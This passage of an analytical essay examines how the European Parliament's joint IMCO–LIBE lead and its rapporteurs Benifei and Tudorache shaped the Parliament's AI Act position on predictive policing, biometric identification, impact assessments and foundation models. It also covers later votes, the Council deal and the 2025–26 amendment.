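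The next paragraph, on the cybersecurity agency, still refers to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which Parliament's own text had replaced. It also lacks the word "in" before "Article 56", as it did in ITRE's opinion. Anyone rewriting the article would probably have noticed at least one of these mistakes, so the co-rapporteurs seem to have taken over ITRE's text more or less unchanged.

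Others besides Maydell shaped the text. Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that Beer, Renew's shadow rapporteur in ITRE, had proposed that providers ensure robustness "with input from the user, where considered necessary". ITRE's final wording is nearly identical. Beer also wanted the cybersecurity agency to define an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, but ITRE gave the agency only a looser role.

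Only 15 of the 83 amendments in ITRE's opinion concerned Articles 15 and 55, and the lead committees had more freedom over the rest. ITRE's proposed definition of a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies test AI before selling it, named the national authorities, the Commission and the EU's data protection supervisor as possible founders. Parliament's version mentions only "a public authority". But the lead committees also accepted some of ITRE's wording that they could have rejected. The joint report of 22 May 2023 includes a new recital on shortages of digital skills and investment that follows ITRE's almost word for word (European Parliament, 2023).

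## How the arrangement affected Parliament's position

Benifei and Tudorache had to agree on everything in their draft report, which IMCO and LIBE would then amend. The European Parliament's draft report (2022), published on 20 April, proposed 309 amendments. In its explanatory statement, the two rapporteurs describe these as the points on which they "could easily agree". The draft therefore helps to separate their shared ideas from those the political groups added later. Parliament went on to rewrite the Commission's proposal on predictive policing, facial recognition, impact assessments and foundation models, but of these changes, only the ban on predictive policing was in the draft.

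### From the draft to the votes

Members tabled some 3,000 amendments, which the two committees debated on 30 June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Vestager later put the number at 3,300 in the plenary debate (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). The rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to merge these into compromise amendments, single texts that several groups would support.

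Little of the negotiation happened in public. The committees discussed compromises for 46 minutes on 26 October 2022, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022). Tudorache spoke, as did Vitanov for the S&D, but Benifei is not listed as a speaker or attendee. Kim Van Sparrentak, a shadow rapporteur for the Greens, told the plenary that the negotiations had taken a year and a half and hundreds of hours.

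The committees voted on 11 May 2023. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* gives the result as 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83 votes in favour and shows how each group's members voted.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| S&D | 23 | 0 | 0 |
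| Renew | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity and Democracy | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No group | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The EPP had reasons to support the text as a whole. In May 2022, its shadow rapporteur Deirdre Clune had complained that some definitions were hard to interpret. The groups later adopted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI, which several groups and industry bodies had requested, according to Mangin in *'AI Act', MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*. They also agreed that a system would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant" risk. In plenary, Kateřina Konečná of The Left objected to this change because systems that help to hire or dismiss workers would no longer automatically be high-risk.

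The full Parliament adopted the report on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 votes on parts of the text, ten of them on Article 5, which contains the bans. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) that Parliament adopted the committees' version word for word, so all attempts to change it failed.

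| Matter | Commission, April 2021 | Draft report, April 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | High-risk, so legal under conditions | Banned if it judges people by their profile, character or past crimes | Banned, including predictions based on location |
| Remote biometric identification in public | No live use by police, with three exceptions | No change | No live use at all; use on recordings only by police, for serious crimes and with a court's permission |
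| Fundamental rights impact assessments | No provision | A mention in an annex | Required of everyone who uses a high-risk system |
| Foundation models | No provision | No special duties, but no exemption | Duties to document models and to assess and reduce their risks |

### Predictive policing and impact assessments

The Commission had classed systems that estimate a person's risk of offending as high-risk. Benifei and Tudorache moved them to the list of bans, arguing that such systems violate human dignity and the presumption of innocence. The S&D and Renew were therefore on the same side from the beginning. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, a joint statement with other organisations, welcomed the ban but argued that it probably missed systems that predict which neighbourhoods will see crime. The adopted position banned those systems too. The EPP concentrated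 its opposition on facial recognition, and neither its speakers in the plenary debate nor the press reports of the votes mention a dispute over predictive policing.

Impact assessments, which would require an organisation to work out how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before using it, were more clearly an S&D demand. The draft report was inconsistent on this. One amendment to an annex would have made public authorities publish a summary of the assessment they had carried out under the regulation, but AlgorithmWatch and its partners found no duty in the draft to carry one out. The rapporteurs may have considered such a duty and failed to agree on it in time.

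When he and Tudorache presented the draft on 11 May 2022, Benifei said he would ask for an assessment that took better account of vulnerable people, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. In June he called the assessment a "crucial point" missing from the Commission's proposal, and Agence Europe described it as an S&D position that several other groups shared. Mangin reports that the groups agreed on 29 March 2023 that all users of high-risk systems would have to carry out such an assessment. Renew had accepted the idea by then.

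Like the S&D, the Greens/EFA group claimed credit for the result. Its press release from the day of the plenary vote, *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), attributed the safeguards on fundamental rights to the Greens. Both groups wanted the assessments, so both claims may be partly true. The EPP's Axel Voss had warned in May 2022 against hindering the development of AI, but Agence Europe's reports don't mention any EPP campaign against the assessments.

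### Foundation models

In April 2022 Benifei and Tudorache refused to exempt general-purpose AI from the law, but they proposed no special duties for the companies that make it. The next month, Tudorache assured those companies that they would bear no "regulatory burden". General-purpose AI includes foundation models, which are large models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The April draft, which came seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, did classify systems as high-risk if they wrote articles or novels that could pass as human work.

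A year later, the committees wanted to require much more of AI developers. Makers of foundation models would have to document their work and assess and limit the risks, or pay fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Makers of generative systems would also have to tell users that AI had produced the content, design the systems not to generate illegal material, and publish a summary of the copyrighted data used in training. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* lists these rules among the late changes to the text.

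The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably explains how far Parliament went on generative AI, and how little the groups argued about it, better than the choice of rapporteurs does. Tudorache told the plenary that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm", and that all the groups had agreed on the new rules. Clune welcomed them for the EPP. The subject was already on the agenda before ChatGPT, however. Madiega notes that the Council's position of 6 December 2022 included provisions on general-purpose AI, and governments must have been working on those for months.

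The final rules were in one respect less strict than the rapporteurs' initial draft, which would have labelled any system that wrote convincing articles as high-risk. Svenja Hahn, Renew's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, said the negotiators had chosen quality standards for systems like ChatGPT over bans or a high-risk label.

### Remote biometric identification

An earlier report on criminal law by the S&D's Vitanov had called for a ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. Yet the rapporteurs' draft left the Commission's partial ban unchanged. Either Renew had not settled its view, or the rapporteurs preferred to postpone a dispute with the EPP. When they presented the draft, several S&D members announced their own amendments for a ban, and Renew later supported a ban too.

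The EPP opposed the ban but won an exception that would let police use the technology on recordings to investigate serious crimes, if a court allowed it. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying* places this compromise after the committee vote of 11 May. That seems to be a mistake, since Agence Europe's report on the vote already describes the exception.

Because the groups could not agree on live identification, the committees voted separately on whether to ban it. The rapporteurs expected a close result, but the ban passed by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions. Twenty-nine EPP members voted on the report as a whole that day, so most of them probably abstained on the ban.

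The EPP tried again in plenary. Its amendments, tabled the week before, would have allowed live identification to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack, or find criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. Jeroen Lenaers, an EPP member, argued that speed was essential because 76% of abducted children who are killed die within three hours of disappearing. Vitanov had expected the EPP to make such an argument. Earlier in the debate, he said that people who want to hide from such systems will find a way, while innocent people will suffer from the systems' errors. His argument is weakest for missing children, who are not trying to hide, but it applies well to terrorists and wanted criminals.

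*MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) reports that the ban survived by 335 votes to 235, and that an EPP recital on the technology's benefits failed by 327 to 233. EDRi puts the majorities in the biometrics votes at between 38 and 94. The upper figure matches the recital vote, but the reported majority of 100 for the ban falls outside the range. If the lower figure is right, about 20 members could have reversed the closest vote by changing sides.

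Benifei accused the EPP of breaking an agreement, saying after the vote that "it's better to respect pacts". But in May he had described the biometric ban as outside the compromise, which was why it needed its own vote. The EPP may have promised to accept the committees' decision in return for the exception for recordings, but if it had not, it did not break an agreement by tabling the amendments.

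### What the joint lead explains

The ban on predictive policing is the best evidence that the joint lead mattered. Both rapporteurs put it in their draft, so its opponents needed a majority to remove it. If the group leaders had followed the October 2021 recommendation to give JURI the joint lead, Benifei would probably have written the draft with Voss, who told the plenary that many of the proposals came from fear. Voss might not have agreed to the ban as easily as Tudorache did. If he had refused, the committees could still have added it later, since no group seems to have opposed it.

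The rapporteurs' control over the text also had limits. Their draft would have let the Commission take over cases that affected people in several countries. In Parliament's position, as reproduced on EUR-Lex, the recital that had described this power instead gives national authorities the right to conduct joint investigations. The political groups rewrote this point even though both rapporteurs had easily agreed on it. Their explanatory statement had presented the Commission's power as a way to make enforcement more uniform.

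The balance of votes explains Parliament's position on biometric identification better than the rapporteurs' posts do. The S&D, the Greens and The Left had 40 of the 102 members who took part in the final committee vote. With Renew's 17 they had 57, a narrow majority and almost exactly the number of votes the ban received. Renew could also have formed a majority with the EPP and the groups further right. Any rapporteur would have needed Renew's support for the ban, whether or not Renew held the other post. Tudorache's post may have made his group more loyal to the committees' text, but Hahn and other Renew members gave their own reasons for opposing facial recognition in public places.

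The choice of LIBE instead of JURI changed who could vote in committee, which could have altered the result there. It is less likely to have altered Parliament's final position, because all members could vote in plenary and a majority still wanted the ban. Parliament had already adopted Vitanov's resolution, part of LIBE's earlier work, two months before LIBE became a joint lead. Even without a joint lead, LIBE could have tabled a ban in plenary as an associated committee. It would then have needed a majority to change the text, whereas in 2023 the EPP needed one.

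Civil society groups can also claim some credit for Parliament's position. In November 2021, 123 organisations signed a statement with nine recommendations for the law. In their review of the draft report, they complained that it lacked a full ban on remote biometric identification and a duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights. Parliament's position included the assessments and most of the ban. EDRi, which had campaigned for the ban with some 80 organisations and a quarter of a million supporters, wrote that Parliament had listened closely to its demands.

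But the campaigners were judging their own success, and S&D and Green members already wanted the same things. Parliament also rejected the campaigners' demands that AI systems be accessible to disabled people and that migrants get stronger protection. An attempt to extend the biometric bans to behavioural profiling failed by 27 votes. The campaign probably helped to keep Renew and the S&D firm on facial recognition, but it could not produce a majority where the groups disagreed.

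### The deal with the Council

Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023 that did not include the total ban on live biometric identification. Parliament's press release on the deal lists three exceptions for the police: searching for victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing a specific terrorist threat, and finding people suspected of certain serious crimes. A court has to approve the use in advance. These exceptions are close to those the EPP had proposed in June, but the pressure for them came mainly from national governments, which had wanted even broader ones.

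The ban on predictive policing survived in a narrower form. Article 5 of the final law forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime only if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits, and it no longer covers predictions about places. Article 27 still requires impact assessments, but mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. The rules on foundation models fared best. All makers of general-purpose models have transparency duties, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

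### The amendment of 2025 and 2026

The first major revision of the AI Act allows a comparison because Parliament's rapporteurs were different. In 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the law as part of a package on digital rules. IMCO and LIBE again led jointly after a dispute between committees, as Bertuzzi reported. This time the S&D held neither rapporteur post. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) names Arba Kokalari of the EPP as rapporteur for IMCO and Michael McNamara of Renew for LIBE. Kokalari, one of only two EPP members to vote against the committees' report in May 2023, promised to tackle "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules". Benifei followed the file as a shadow rapporteur.

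The committees adopted their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, which is 86% in favour, compared with 82% in 2023. With so few votes against, the S&D as a group is very unlikely to have opposed the text. Both pairs of rapporteurs won large majorities, so a large majority is little evidence of how much influence their own groups had.

The final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which gave companies much of the relief that Kokalari had promised. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In 2023 the S&D had wanted new bans, so this part of the outcome suited the group, though that does not establish that Benifei obtained it.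 The amendment shows that new bans could be added with an EPP member in Benifei's former post.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of replacing an S&D rapporteur with one from the EPP, because Parliament's makeup and the Commission's aims had also changed. The 2024 election moved Parliament to the right, and the EPP could now form a majority with groups to its right, without Renew or the S&D. In 2021 the Commission had proposed new duties for companies, and members argued about how many to add. By 2025 it was proposing to relax and delay duties already in law, so even an S&D rapporteur would have started from a text meant to lighten them.
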